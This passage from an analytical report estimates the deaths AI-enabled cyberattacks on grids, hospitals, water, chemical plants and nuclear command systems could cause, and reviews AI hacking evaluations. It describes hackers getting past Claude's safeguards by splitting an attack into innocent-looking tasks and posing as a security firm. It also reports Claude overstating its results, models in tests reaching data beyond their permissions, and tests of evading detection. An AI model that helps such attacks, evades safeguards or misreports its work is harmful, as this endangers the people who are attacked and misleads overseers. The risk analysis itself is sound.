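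This seems right about the extremes, but many attackers fall in between. A moderately capable state might have a few dozen skilled hackers and a serious grievance, and lack only the staff to attack a hundred sites at once. AI could help make up for that shortage. The threat of retaliation also deters attackers only if the victim can identify them. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which could tempt states to attack if they expect to escape blame.

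The exception for active conflict is also large. Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026 while American special forces were seizing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Zonouz attributes the blackout to manipulation of the industrial controllers that manage the flow of electricity, and says that nobody bombed a transmission tower or cut a line. If he is right, a leading state has shown that it will attack a capital's grid during a military operation. Even so, a blackout in one city is far smaller than a week without power for 100 million people. As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its own grid, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026).

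GovAI thinks an attack causing $10 billion in damage would be qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one and may make a better threshold. At the same cost per person, that would mean a week without power for 10 million people, or about 17 hours for 100 million. Attacking a handful of large utilities might be enough to cause the first. In one attack that Murray and colleagues modelled, for example, hackers target a utility with 7–9 million customers, and about 1 million of them lose power. GovAI still considers the $100 billion scenario useful for understanding cyber risks to infrastructure more broadly.

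### How blackouts kill

Some people die in a blackout because the machines keeping them alive lose power. Patients at home may depend on electric ventilators or oxygen devices, and many have only a few hours of battery power. They call ambulances or go to hospital, where they compete for care with everyone else the blackout has hurt.

Other people die because they run petrol generators indoors or heat a room with a cooking stove. The fumes contain carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas they can't smell. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review of research on disasters, describes carbon monoxide poisoning as a major hazard after widespread power failures.

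A blackout also makes ordinary illness more dangerous. When New York City lost power on 14 August 2003, lifts and underground trains stopped, so frail people had to climb stairs and walk home. Rescuers carried out 800 lift rescues in the affected area, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of an outage around Tokyo. Ambulances took longer to arrive, and pharmacies closed. The disaster review cites an estimate of about 90 excess deaths in the city, an increase of 28%. People aged 65 to 74 were at greatest risk.

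Most of those people did not die in accidents that anyone would blame on a power cut. Official counts can miss many such deaths, as they did in Spain in 2025. Officials confirmed seven deaths from the ten-hour blackout, but *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* estimates that 167 more people than expected died in Spain over the next two days, with a wide range of 28 to 300. It found no rise in Portugal. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths over three days. Its range ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so that estimate alone doesn't rule out that the blackout killed nobody. The evidence was much clearer for people aged 65 to 84, in whom deaths rose by 7.9%.

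The danger of a blackout depends heavily on the weather, because most homes lose their heating or air conditioning without power. Even a gas boiler usually needs electricity. The review *Factors That Influence Climate Change-Related Mortality in the United States* reports that power cuts during cold spells are associated with more deaths from all causes. In Texas, 231 of 1,174 nursing homes reported losing power or water during the 2021 storm. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* links that loss to a 0.13% higher mortality rate. If the figure is in percentage points, that is about 13 extra deaths per 10,000 residents. By contrast, the Tokyo study found that the outage there had little effect on mortality.

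Loss of water takes longer to become deadly. Pumps need electricity to keep pipes under pressure and move sewage, so taps may run on stored water for a day or two and then stop. Hospitals have generators, but the refineries and filling stations that supply their fuel need electricity too. A week-long blackout could exhaust many of these backups, though a ten-hour one would strain almost none of them.

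### How many people would a week-long blackout kill?

One way to estimate the toll is to apply the death rates from past blackouts to GovAI's 100 million people. Spain, New York and Texas provide three rates, and Puerto Rico provides a fourth from a much longer emergency. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of the island's grid in September 2017, and many residents had no electricity for months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018, in a population of about 3.3 million, and the island's government adopted their figure as the official toll.

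| Event | Deaths | People | Period | Deaths per million | Deaths at the same rate among 100 million people in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 167 | 48.6 million | 10 hours | 3.4 | 5,800 |
| New York City, 2003 | 90 | 8 million | About a day | 11 | 7,900 |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 | 12 million | 5 days | 21 | 2,900 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 2,975 | 3.3 million | 23 weeks | 900 | 3,900 |

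The last column is the deaths per million divided by the length of the period in weeks, then multiplied by 100. For New York, 11.25 deaths per million in one day becomes about 79 per million in a week, or 7,900 deaths among 100 million people.

These results illustrate scale and are not a forecast. They shouldn't inspire too much confidence just because they are closer together than one might expect from such different events. The statistical range for Spain alone puts its result between about 1,000 and about 10,000. The Texan figure is an official count of deaths from the storm, which probably misses some deaths and includes others that would have happened without the blackout. Not all the Texans who lost power were without it for five days. In Puerto Rico, the hurricane also wrecked homes and roads, and people got their electricity back at different times.

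A different method gives a similar answer. About 0.9% of Americans die each year, so around 17,000 people in a population of 100 million die in an ordinary week. Deaths in New York briefly ran 28% above normal. If a blackout raised deaths by that much across the whole population for a full week, it would kill about 4,800 people.

The table assumes that deaths rise in proportion to the length of the blackout, and this is the largest uncertainty. Deaths might rise more slowly. The first hours are the most dangerous for someone on a ventilator, and some of the people who die early were so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway. As the blackout continues, neighbours also check on each other, relatives drive patients to places that have power, and officials open shelters and bring in generators.

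A blackout that lasts twice as long might also kill more than twice as many people, because some supplies last for a few days and then run out together. Missing three dialysis sessions is far more dangerous for a kidney patient than missing one. A hospital may cope well for three days, then run out of diesel for its generators just as the water pressure fails. If that happened across a region, many more people could die on the seventh day than on the first.

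Outside help would also be scarcer than in past blackouts. American utilities send line crews to help each other after natural disasters, according to National Academies reports. A blackout of 100 million people would leave fewer unaffected utilities to send crews and many more places that needed them, and companies that feared the next attack might keep their crews at home. None of the four events involved extreme heat over a large inland region. The death toll could be well above the range in the table if air conditioning failed for a week during a severe heatwave, or below it if the blackout happened during a mild week in spring.

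At the same rates, a $10 billion attack that cut off 10 million people for a week would kill about 300 to 800 people, and a week-long blackout affecting 1 million would kill about 30 to 80. The Californian and New York laws count serious injuries as well as deaths towards their threshold of more than 50 people, so an attack on part of a single large utility could plausibly meet it if the power stayed off for a week.

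### Claims of far higher tolls

Some campaigners for better grid protection expect far more deaths. Secure the Grid's *Grid Vulnerability Assessment* (2024) says that a 30-day nationwide blackout would "kill vast swaths of the population". The book *Blackout Warfare* calls attacks on the grid an imminent and existential threat to Western civilisation. The best-known version of the claim, that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year, comes from debates in the US Congress about electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that could damage electronics over a wide area.

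Past death rates are far below 90%. Applied to the whole American population of about 340 million, the rates in the table would give roughly 40,000 to 115,000 deaths in 30 days and 500,000 to 1.4 million in a year. A 90% toll would be more than 300 million. In Puerto Rico, where the emergency lasted for months, about 0.09% of the population died as a result, which is one-thousandth of the 90% rate.

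Puerto Rico does not refute the claim, though, because ships and aircraft brought in food, fuel, generators and repair crews from places that still had electricity. The campaigners are describing a country that can't get such help. Secure the Grid defines its 30-day disaster as a blackout "without the critical infrastructures that rely on electricity", so water, fuel and communications have failed too. If they all stayed down nationwide for a year and no help came, tens of millions of deaths would be believable, because modern cities can't feed themselves and few people live within walking distance of a farm that could feed them.

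The argument is weaker on how a cyberattack would cause such a year. The attack would have to destroy equipment across all three American interconnections, which are separate from one another, and prevent operators from running even a reduced grid for hospitals, waterworks and refineries. Foreign countries would also have to be unable or unwilling to send food and fuel. A nuclear pulse might destroy a lot of equipment at once, but a hacker would have to find a way to damage each type. Secure the Grid's own example of an attack that could be repeated after repairs is a physical assault on transformers and power lines.

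Another common claim is that an attacker could cause a widespread blackout by disabling only a few targets. A Council on Foreign Relations memo mentions a scenario in which the loss of nine transformers could cause widespread outages. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* repeats a stronger warning by Jon Wellinghoff, a former head of the federal energy regulator, that losing nine substations could black out the country for more than 18 months. Losing a few critical sites could plausibly start a very wide cascade on a day of high demand. It is much less clear why the blackout would last 18 months, since most of the grid's other equipment would survive and operators could reconnect it in parts. The industry has also increased its reserves of high-voltage transformers, according to the National Academies. In its memo, the Council on Foreign Relations expects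 outages from a cyberattack to last days in most places.

Hurricanes are a more realistic guide to very bad blackouts, because they destroy lines and substations across whole states and engineers still rebuild the grid. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) compares cyberattacks with hurricanes and is sceptical: "The fear is real – even if the risk may not be." But an attacker who still had access to the grid's computers could adapt to the repair crews, which a hurricane can't do. A blackout lasting weeks would become much more plausible if attackers could find new ways in faster than engineers could shut them out.

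## What other targets could turn a cyberattack into mass deaths?

Besides causing a long blackout, a cyberattack could plausibly kill thousands of people in two ways: by disabling a large share of a country's hospitals for weeks, or by leading a nuclear power to launch its missiles by mistake. The evidence is much better for hospitals, but a nuclear war could kill vastly more people. Attacks on water systems, chemical plants, emergency calls and supply chains are more likely to kill tens or hundreds, though rare versions of some of these attacks could be far worse.

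### Water

Treatment plants add small doses of chemicals to water, such as chlorine to kill germs and lye to make the water less acidic. An attacker who gained access to the controllers that set these doses could make them add far too much lye or no chlorine, and perhaps hide the change from the operators. People would die only if they drank enough of the water before anyone noticed.

Poisoning a city this way is difficult. A dosing pump has a maximum speed, and its tank holds a limited amount of chemical. Separate instruments usually test the water again before it leaves the plant, and the water then spends hours or days in storage tanks and pipes. Badly overdosed water also tastes wrong.

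In February 2021, a water plant operator in Oldsmar, a Florida town of about 15,000 people, saw the cursor on his screen move and raise the lye setting from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He changed it back at once. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes and that alarms would have caught the change. The FBI later couldn't confirm an intrusion, and a former city manager blamed an employee's mistake.

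Germs are more dangerous than chemicals in this respect, because people can't taste them. In 1993 a parasite got through a treatment plant in Milwaukee. Around 400,000 people fell ill and roughly 70 died, most of whom had AIDS. The city's waterworks supplied about 800,000 people, so the same death rate among 10 million would mean about 900 deaths. The rate would probably be lower in a rich country today, because far fewer people have untreated AIDS. The germs also have to be in the river or lake during the attack, and the attacker would need to succeed at many plants or at a few of the largest. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems.

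Cutting off a city's water is easier than contaminating it, but everyone notices, so officials can send tankers and bottled water. A reasonable guess is that an attack on one large city would kill tens of people and attacks on several would kill hundreds. The toll could reach thousands where cholera is present and hospitals are weak. The cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010 killed almost 10,000 people.

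### Chemical plants and dams

To cause mass deaths at a chemical plant, an attacker would have to make a tank overheat, burst or release its contents, and the gas would have to reach people before they could get away. The plant's safety controllers are meant to prevent this, and the Triton attack showed that hackers can reach them. But engineers usually study each process for ways it could go wrong, and good practice is to have at least one safeguard that no computer controls. At a well-designed plant, an attacker may therefore be unable to cause a disaster through computer commands alone.

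The attacker would also have trouble testing the attack beforehand. The makers of Stuxnet, the software that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, reportedly tested it on real equipment first. An AI system can read a plant's manuals, but it can't easily experiment on machinery the attacker doesn't have.

Few organisations can rely on isolation from the internet for protection. In a 2024 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, only 16% of organisations kept their operational technology (OT) or safety systems physically disconnected from other networks.

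The number of deaths from chemical accidents varies widely. In 2005 a train crash released about 60 tons of chlorine in Graniteville, a small town in South Carolina, and killed nine people. In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a highly toxic gas into crowded neighbourhoods at night and killed several thousand people within days. Several of the plant's safety systems were out of service at the time. A successful attack on a chemical plant would therefore probably kill tens of people, but it could kill thousands where safeguards are poor and many people live nearby.

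A dam failure could kill even more people. When the Banqiao dam in China collapsed during a typhoon in 1975, the floods drowned at least 26,000 people, according to official figures. To cause a similar disaster, a hacker would probably have to keep the floodgates shut during an extreme storm and stop the staff from opening them by hand. The hacker would have to wait for such a storm, so this plan wouldn't suit anyone who wants to attack on a particular day.

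### How one flaw can stop thousands of sites

A relief valve or an alert operator protects one site. To kill thousands, an attacker would usually need many sites to fail at once, and the easiest way might be to cause a common-mode failure through a component they share.

The best evidence of how this could unfold comes from an accident caused by CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that this affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers are large organisations that other people depend on. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some ports and factories closed briefly.

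*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. It used a system, already built to detect ransomware attacks, that checked from outside whether hospitals' internet services responded. Of the 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 had a direct role in patient care, including access to scans and the monitoring of unborn babies. The study covered only organisations that used one brand of patient-records software. It couldn't show whether staff had found a way around the problem, and it didn't measure deaths.

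CrowdStrike corrected the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took much longer. According to the timeline in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, the correction came three minutes before staff at ECU Health, an American hospital group, received their first reports of crashes. ECU Health still needed about 30 hours before it could close its emergency command centre, because crashed computers couldn't download the correction and someone had to go to each one and repair it by hand.

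Of the hospital outages that Tully and colleagues could time by scanning networks, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days. CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz* reports that Delta, the worst-affected airline, returned to normal after six days. By 29 July, about 99% of the affected software was running again, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

A deliberate attack of the same breadth could disrupt computers for much longer. CrowdStrike told its customers how to recover, and the crash left their files intact. An attacker could erase the files and might also target the backups. Recovery could then take weeks, as it often does after ransomware.

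But CrowdStrike could reach millions of computers because its customers had given it access. An attacker would have to take over a supplier's update system without anyone noticing, or find a flaw they could exploit on millions of machines without any user clicking on anything. Such flaws are increasingly rare. An attacker could also combine many lesser flaws, but would then have to break into the victims separately.

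AI could make common-mode failures more likely. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) points out that if a few AI systems write most of the world's software, they may repeat the same weaknesses in different companies' products. A few AI systems that defend many networks could create the same problem. Lohn also notes that the industry already relies on shared code and a handful of security suppliers, and that developers could instruct AI systems to vary their work. It therefore isn't clear whether AI will make this problem worse.

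### Many hospitals at once

When ransomware hits one hospital, its neighbours take many of its patients. This also happened during WannaCry in 2017, even though the attack infected dozens of English hospitals. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions fell by about 6% at infected hospitals, but activity across the whole service did not change significantly. The attack also stopped within a day.

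A longer ransomware attack in San Diego in May 2021 affected neighbouring hospitals. For four weeks it disrupted four hospitals that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* compares those weeks with the four weeks before at two emergency departments that weren't attacked.

| Measure at the two neighbouring emergency departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Change |
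|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 | +15% |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | +35% |
| Typical wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | +48% |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | +128% |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | +114% |

The neighbouring hospitals had twice as many stroke patients as before, but those patients didn't wait longer for a brain scan. Other patients may have fared worse. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) studied hospitals next to an attacked one and found the steep fall in survival after cardiac arrest that Straw and colleagues cite.

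Because of this spare capacity, simultaneous attacks can kill more people than the same attacks spread over a year. Suppose a city has four hospitals, each of which normally treats 100 patients and could manage 130. If one fails, the other three have room for 390 of the city's 400 patients, so 10 go without a place. If two fail together, the remaining two have room for 260, so 140 go without. If the two failed in different months, only 20 patients in total would go without.

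Neprash and colleagues found that ransomware raises the death rate of older inpatients by about 1.27 percentage points, which allows a rough estimate of the toll. Around half a million people are in American hospitals on an ordinary day. If half of them are 65 or older, ransomware that hit a third of hospitals, as the CrowdStrike outage did, would affect about 85,000 older patients and kill roughly 1,100 of them. If it hit every hospital, about 3,200 would die.

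These figures, like the count by Neprash and colleagues, leave out many people whom an attack could harm. The death rate they use also comes from attacks in which most neighbouring hospitals still worked. A weeks-long attack on a third of hospitals could therefore kill several thousand people. The toll would be much lower if most hospitals recovered within hours, as they did in July 2024.

Such an attack would be hard to organise but does not seem far-fetched. In September 2020, a single ransomware attack affected more than 200 facilities across the United States because they belonged to the same group. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, told Axios that someone could already, in theory, ask an AI model to pick out vulnerable hospitals and then try to knock them offline. His warning is an informed opinion from Axios' *The Big One*, which collects the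 views of seven former officials and security experts.

### Emergency calls and transport

The CrowdStrike outage affected some hospitals whose own systems kept working, because local emergency call centres were down, according to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024). Help comes late if a call doesn't connect or the dispatcher can't see where the ambulances are. But call centres can often pass calls to a neighbouring area or work with radios and paper, and some patients can get a lift to hospital.

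A delay of minutes in treating cardiac arrest can be fatal. About 350,000 Americans a year have a cardiac arrest outside hospital and roughly 10% survive, which is around 100 survivors a day. A nationwide failure of emergency calls would therefore add at most about 100 cardiac arrest deaths a day. Strokes, injuries and fires might raise the total to several hundred deaths a day. A failure that lasted a few hours in one region would probably kill fewer than ten people.

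Most transport systems are designed to stop when something goes wrong. Railway signals turn red and airlines ground their planes, which is expensive but rarely kills anyone. The danger is greater for vehicles that can't stop safely. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore, killing six workers. That was an accident, but hackers who disabled a ship at the wrong moment could have the same effect. An attack that crashed a full airliner might kill a few hundred people, though pilots can fly without most ground computers.

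### Food and medicine

Supermarkets, pharmacies and hospitals depend on computers to order stock, and many keep only small reserves. If attackers disabled a few large distributors or the systems that process payments, shelves would start to empty within days. People would not die immediately, because households have some food and most patients have some medicine left.

This delay is the main protection because it gives people time to respond. Companies can write orders on paper, rivals can take over deliveries, and governments can send lorries or let pharmacists hand out medicine without the usual checks. In February 2024 ransomware disabled Change Healthcare, which processes prescriptions and insurance claims for much of the United States. Many pharmacies had trouble for weeks, but no mass deaths followed. In June 2025 an attack on the grocery distributor United Natural Foods left some shops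 short of stock, with no known deaths.

Supplies that spoil quickly or have no substitute are a bigger worry. Straw and colleagues mention a ransomware attack that caused a national blood shortage and delayed life-saving operations. They also consider people with cancer or diabetes especially vulnerable, because their treatment depends on digital systems and they can deteriorate fast. About 2 million Americans have type 1 diabetes and would die within days or weeks without insulin. If a long supply chain failure killed one in a thousand of them, about 2,000 people would die. Nobody has measured how likely that proportion is, so an estimate of hundreds to thousands of deaths is little more than a guess.

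The danger would grow if several systems failed together. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* imagines an attack in 2030 in which Americans lose power, phones, banking, food and fuel at once, while hospitals run down their backup supplies. It warns that the American agency coordinating the response lacks clear authority to direct other parts of the government. But the scenario doesn't explain how an attacker would cause all these failures. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios that he expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense for attackers to use up their best methods on everything.

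### War by mistake

Every death described so far would follow directly from the failure of a computer system. A cyberattack could also kill people indirectly, by starting or widening a war.

Decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to military retaliation. States have mostly responded with more hacking, arrests or sanctions, and no government treated NotPetya as a reason for war, despite billions of dollars in damage. Governments have good reason to hold back, because military retaliation risks a far more destructive conflict, and even hostile governments can usually contact each other before they respond. Lohn reports an argument that cyberattacks can even ease tensions, because they let a government retaliate without military force.

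But the means of contact are less reliable than they were. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended a Cold War communications link to cover cyber incidents. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Kremlin indicated that a US-Russian hotline was not in use.

Nuclear powers rely on satellites, radars and communications networks to detect an attack and send orders to their forces. The main danger is that some of these systems also serve conventional troops, an overlap analysts call entanglement. An intruder trying to disable a conventional radar network could therefore accidentally disable part of a nuclear warning system. Even an intruder who only wants to read messages may look like a saboteur, since both need the same access.

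Suppose that during a crisis, a country's officers see that someone has entered a network connected to their nuclear forces. They know that an enemy planning a first strike would want to disable that network. If they wait and a strike comes, they could lose the ability to retaliate, so they are under pressure to use their weapons before that happens.

Leaders deciding whether to fire nuclear missiles may have very little time to find out what is happening. Herbert Lin, an American scholar of cyber conflict, notes that Russian intercontinental missiles would reach the United States in about 25 minutes. In that time the Americans would have to detect the launch, work out whether it was aimed at their missile fields, decide whether to fire and carry out the decision.

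The risk of nuclear escalation depends heavily on which systems an attack hits:

| Target | What highly autonomous AI agents could change | Chance to prevent escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian computer systems, such as banks and hospitals | More severe disruption across a whole sector | Good, because governments have time to talk |
| Physical infrastructure, such as power grids and ports | More destruction | Limited, because a state that does this deliberately is probably ready for conventional war already |
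| Conventional military systems linked to nuclear ones | More frequent intrusions, which may spread in unexpected ways | Poor, because leaders may have only minutes |

The judgement about physical infrastructure assumes deliberate damage. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told Axios that a state could lose control of an AI agent inside systems that supply food or water and cause an outage by accident. He also said the United States would not necessarily confine its response to cyberspace. A government could therefore cause serious damage without having prepared for war, and would then have to persuade its victim that the damage was accidental.

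AI could raise the risk of escalation partly by increasing the number of attacks. As an illustration, if each intrusion into a military network had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a nuclear crisis, ten intrusions a year would create a yearly risk of 0.1%, and a thousand would raise it to nearly 10%. Autonomous agents may also behave in ways their operators didn't expect. A state that knows little about its rival's networks might not realise which ones have a nuclear role. A criminal's agent could also stray into these systems and lead the victim to blame a hostile government.

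Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worries about AI systems that both carry out and detect cyberattacks, because leaders may trust their output too much. Lohn thinks AI could also have a benefit, because if it makes cyberattacks easier, governments may be more likely to answer a cyberattack with another one instead of physical force.

There is some evidence that nuclear systems have had dangerous flaws. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, described a firewall problem in the 1990s that could have let outsiders send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. But US military leaders have told the Senate that the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems is fairly small, because the old equipment has few connections for hackers to use. That protection may weaken as the armed forces replace the equipment with faster, better-connected systems.

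Computer errors have already caused false alarms of missile attack. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and stood down. The episode shows the value of independent sensors and sceptical staff, but an attacker who corrupted several sensors at once could defeat this kind of check.

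A nuclear war could kill far more people than anything else a cyberattack could cause. A single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a large city, and a full war between the United States and Russia would kill tens of millions directly. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could then starve, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so that figure is much less certain than the direct toll.

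### Which pathways matter most?

The table orders the pathways roughly by how many deaths they could cause in a severe case. The evidence ranking runs from 1 (strongest) to 6 (weakest). Both rankings involve a good deal of judgement.

| Pathway | How people die | Deaths in a severe case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war by mistake | Through escalation | Hundreds of thousands to billions | 6: the shared networks are real, but no known cyberattack has caused a nuclear crisis |
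| Many hospitals at once | Directly | About 1,000 to several thousand | 1: ransomware has measurably raised death rates |
| Chemical plants and dams | Directly | Usually tens, but thousands at the worst sites | 4: the high tolls come from accidents, and Triton killed nobody |
| Food and medicine | Directly | Hundreds to thousands | 5: past attacks caused shortages but few known deaths |
| Water | Directly | Tens to hundreds | 3: hackers have disrupted supplies, but the deaths come from accidental contamination |
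| Emergency calls and transport | Directly | Tens to hundreds | 2: software failures have disrupted both, and delays in emergency care are known to kill |

A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would cause very roughly 3,000 to 8,000 deaths, which ranks it just above hospitals. It would also disrupt most of the other civilian systems in the table, so the tolls can't simply be added.

Hospitals stand out because they rank high on both measures. Whether nuclear escalation deserves more attention depends on a probability that nobody knows. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an AI-enabled cyberattack would lead to a war that killed 50 million people, the average would be 5,000 deaths a year. A 1 in 10 yearly chance of a hospital attack that killed 3,000 people would average 300 deaths a year. But if the yearly chance of such a war were 1 in 10 million, the average would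 be 5 deaths a year, and we can't tell from the historical record which probability is closer to the truth.

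## How much does AI add to what attackers can do?

AI can already carry out most of the steps needed to take over a small, poorly protected network, and the best models can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in real products. In real attacks, though, people have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and with less skill. AI probably gives the most help to criminal gangs and to states that have a grievance but few trained hackers. Hospitals and small utilities are most at risk from these attackers because they are often the slowest to fix known flaws.

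### What AI models can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are short tasks that each require a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Others take place in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together.

One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished the range before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

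AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. That rise alone is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good models would differ by at least three successes in ten about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a range called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version got stuck in the office part of the network, so its attempts didn't test what it could do to the controls. The Cooling Tower result matters more for physical harm, because it shows that a model can get from a foothold to industrial controls in a simulation without a person choosing each step.

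AISI also estimates the length of tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, is 16 minutes. After a year, that would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

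Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research organisation Epoch AI combined cyber test scores into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also can't measure the newest models precisely, because they solve nearly all of its tasks. The longest task in its short suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. For most tasks, AISI used experts' estimates of how long a person would need instead of timing people. To compare old models with new ones, AISI limits how much text a model can process per task, so its results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

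A test from September 2026 comes closer to real conditions. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, without planting any flaws for the model to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Irregular also ran multi-stage attack scenarios and smaller tasks, including some that test whether a model can evade detection.

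| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are predictions and don't seem very accurate, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The flaws Astra found are more informative. They included a zero-day in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server, and another in a common browser, though Irregular had switched off a protection that would normally contain the damage. Nobody had planted these flaws as a test, and GPT-5.6 Sol had missed them.

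According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Irregular saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. These findings can both be true, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. Most hospitals and small utilities are not well protected.

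### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges have no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access to the whole network. If each of 32 steps had an independent 2% chance of alerting a defender who then stopped the attack, an otherwise perfect attacker would finish 52% of the time. At 5% per step, the success rate would fall to 19%, and at 10% to about 3%.

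In Irregular's table, Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking in and at carrying out long attacks, but hardly any better at staying hidden (last row). An attacker preparing a simultaneous attack on dozens of power companies would need stealth more than any other skill. GovAI sees coordination as the main obstacle to such an attack. If stealth continues to improve more slowly than other skills, AI will add more to quick attacks on single targets than to slow campaigns against many.

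But many real networks resemble the ranges. A small waterworks may have no security staff, and a hospital may have nobody watching its network overnight. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has gained access, which attackers often do with stolen passwords. The lack of defenders in the ranges is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could take over a major bank, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could disable a rural hospital.

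AISI has also had models look for flaws in its own live systems. It reports that several models found and exploited critical flaws that its staff had missed and have since fixed, and that the most capable models combined flaws to reach data they had no permission to see. For part of the exercise, the models read AISI's source code, which an outside attacker often wouldn't have, so the results don't show how well they would do as intruders. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which should give a better measure of this.

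### How attackers have used AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by breaking the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a legitimate security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the campaign, while people made a handful of important decisions.

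The hackers got into only a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to verify its account.

The 80–90% figure describes labour, so it doesn't mean that AI made the attacks 80–90% more likely to succeed. Saving labour still matters a great deal, because if a campaign needs only 10–20% of the human work it used to, the same team can run five to ten campaigns at once, until it runs short of something else.

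The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks. In one of its examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords. The devices the attacker broke into had weak passwords and didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In another example, from June 2026, attackers used several AI agents to run a laboratory for malicious software. The agents searched published research for new techniques, tested them against different security products and reported which techniques escaped detection.

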